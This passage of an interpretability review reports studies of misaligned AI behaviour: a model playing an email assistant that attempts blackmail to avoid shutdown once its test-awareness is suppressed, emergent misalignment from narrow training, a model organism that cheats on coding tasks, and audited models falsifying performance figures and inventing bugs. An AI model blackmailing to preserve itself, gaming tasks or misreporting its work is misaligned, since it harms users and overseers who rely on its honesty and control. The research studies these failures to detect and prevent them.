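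Anthropic has continued this research with later models. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that, in the 2026 card, Anthropic also looked for test awareness that the model did not mention, and studied the effect of suppressing that awareness.

In the workspace study, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While the model was still reading the emails, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake", "fictional", "leverage" and "blackmail". The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

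| | Intact model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the runs were independent and both conditions had the same underlying rate, all 13 attempts would fall in the second group in only about 1 in 10,000 experiments.

Nanda suggests a less interesting explanation, that removing the direction for "test" may simply stop the model from writing the word. The model reasons in writing before it acts, so leaving out the word could change what it does next even if it still recognized the test internally. But he thinks there is some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7%, those runs would include three or four attempts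 on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%.

These figures compare the altered model only with the intact one. Given the GLM-5 result, removing 30 unrelated word directions would be a useful further control. The experiment is evidence that these directions contribute to the model's restraint in this scenario. They are not the only reason for it, since the altered model still declined in 167 of 180 runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

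### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and two studies from 2025 traced it to structures inside the model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's SAE features before and after training that made it misaligned. Several features that became more active seemed to represent characters with bad intentions, and the most influential was one for a toxic persona. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made misaligned models behave better. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model and removed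 it from others trained on different data, which made those models less misaligned too.

These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the interventions work in both directions. The direction also transfers between models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training run. But a shared direction is only part of the mechanism. Soligo and colleagues' smallest misaligned model had nine tiny trained components, of which six contributed to misalignment in general and two only to misalignment in the subject of the training data. The results also don't show that misalignment from ordinary training would use the same direction.

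Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes models that became "evil", flattering or prone to making things up after training on flawed data, including wrong answers to mathematics problems. Steering against the direction for each trait reversed these changes but also made the models less capable, so some of the improvement might have come from general damage to the model. The researchers therefore also tried steering *toward* the bad trait during training, which reduces how much training shifts the weights toward it. This largely prevented the trait with little loss of ability, which is better evidence that the direction is part of how training produces the trait.

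### Reading intentions from single words

Gurnee and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens to look for misalignment without intervening. One of the models they studied was a model organism that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while it showed almost none for a baseline model.

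Earlier versions of the organism make this result harder to interpret. The organism was first trained on invented documents about cheating. It learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned only later, through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The suspicious words were already common after the document training alone, so they may reflect the content of the documents as much as the model's dispositions. In another organism, which Marks and colleagues trained to get high scores from reward models, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions. Nanda was impressed, but noted that such training tends to make its subject appear in all contexts, much as Minder and colleagues had found.

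In audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed falsified performance figures, and "fake" while it invented a software bug. Anthropic describes the lens as revealing the model's intentions in the first case. But "fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 recognized fabricated search results and when Sonnet 4.5 recognized a staged scenario, so the same word can appear both when a model is deceiving and when it detects deception by others. Nanda expects the lens to help investigators form hypotheses, but to produce many false positives if developers use it to monitor for hidden deception.

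### Training that changes the workspace

A training experiment provides the best-tested link between the J-space and safe behavior. If models reason with representations of things they might say, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the case, not on how to act in the tasks. They did not ask it to reflect during the tests.

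In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had fabricated a bug. In the other, it had a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Scores run from 0 for full honesty to 1 for open deception. After training, words such as "honest" and "ethical" became more active in the J-space during the tests, so the researchers removed the directions for these words from both the original and the trained model.

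| Test | Original | Trained | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing these directions eliminates almost all of the benefit of training. The original model's score doesn't change, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. On the second test, only about a quarter of the benefit depends on the removed directions. Training lowers the score by 0.33 before the ablation and by 0.25 after it. The trained model's own score rises from 0.05 to 0.23, about half of the original benefit, but this overstates the effect because removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the benefit comes from other concepts, or from changes that the lens does not detect.
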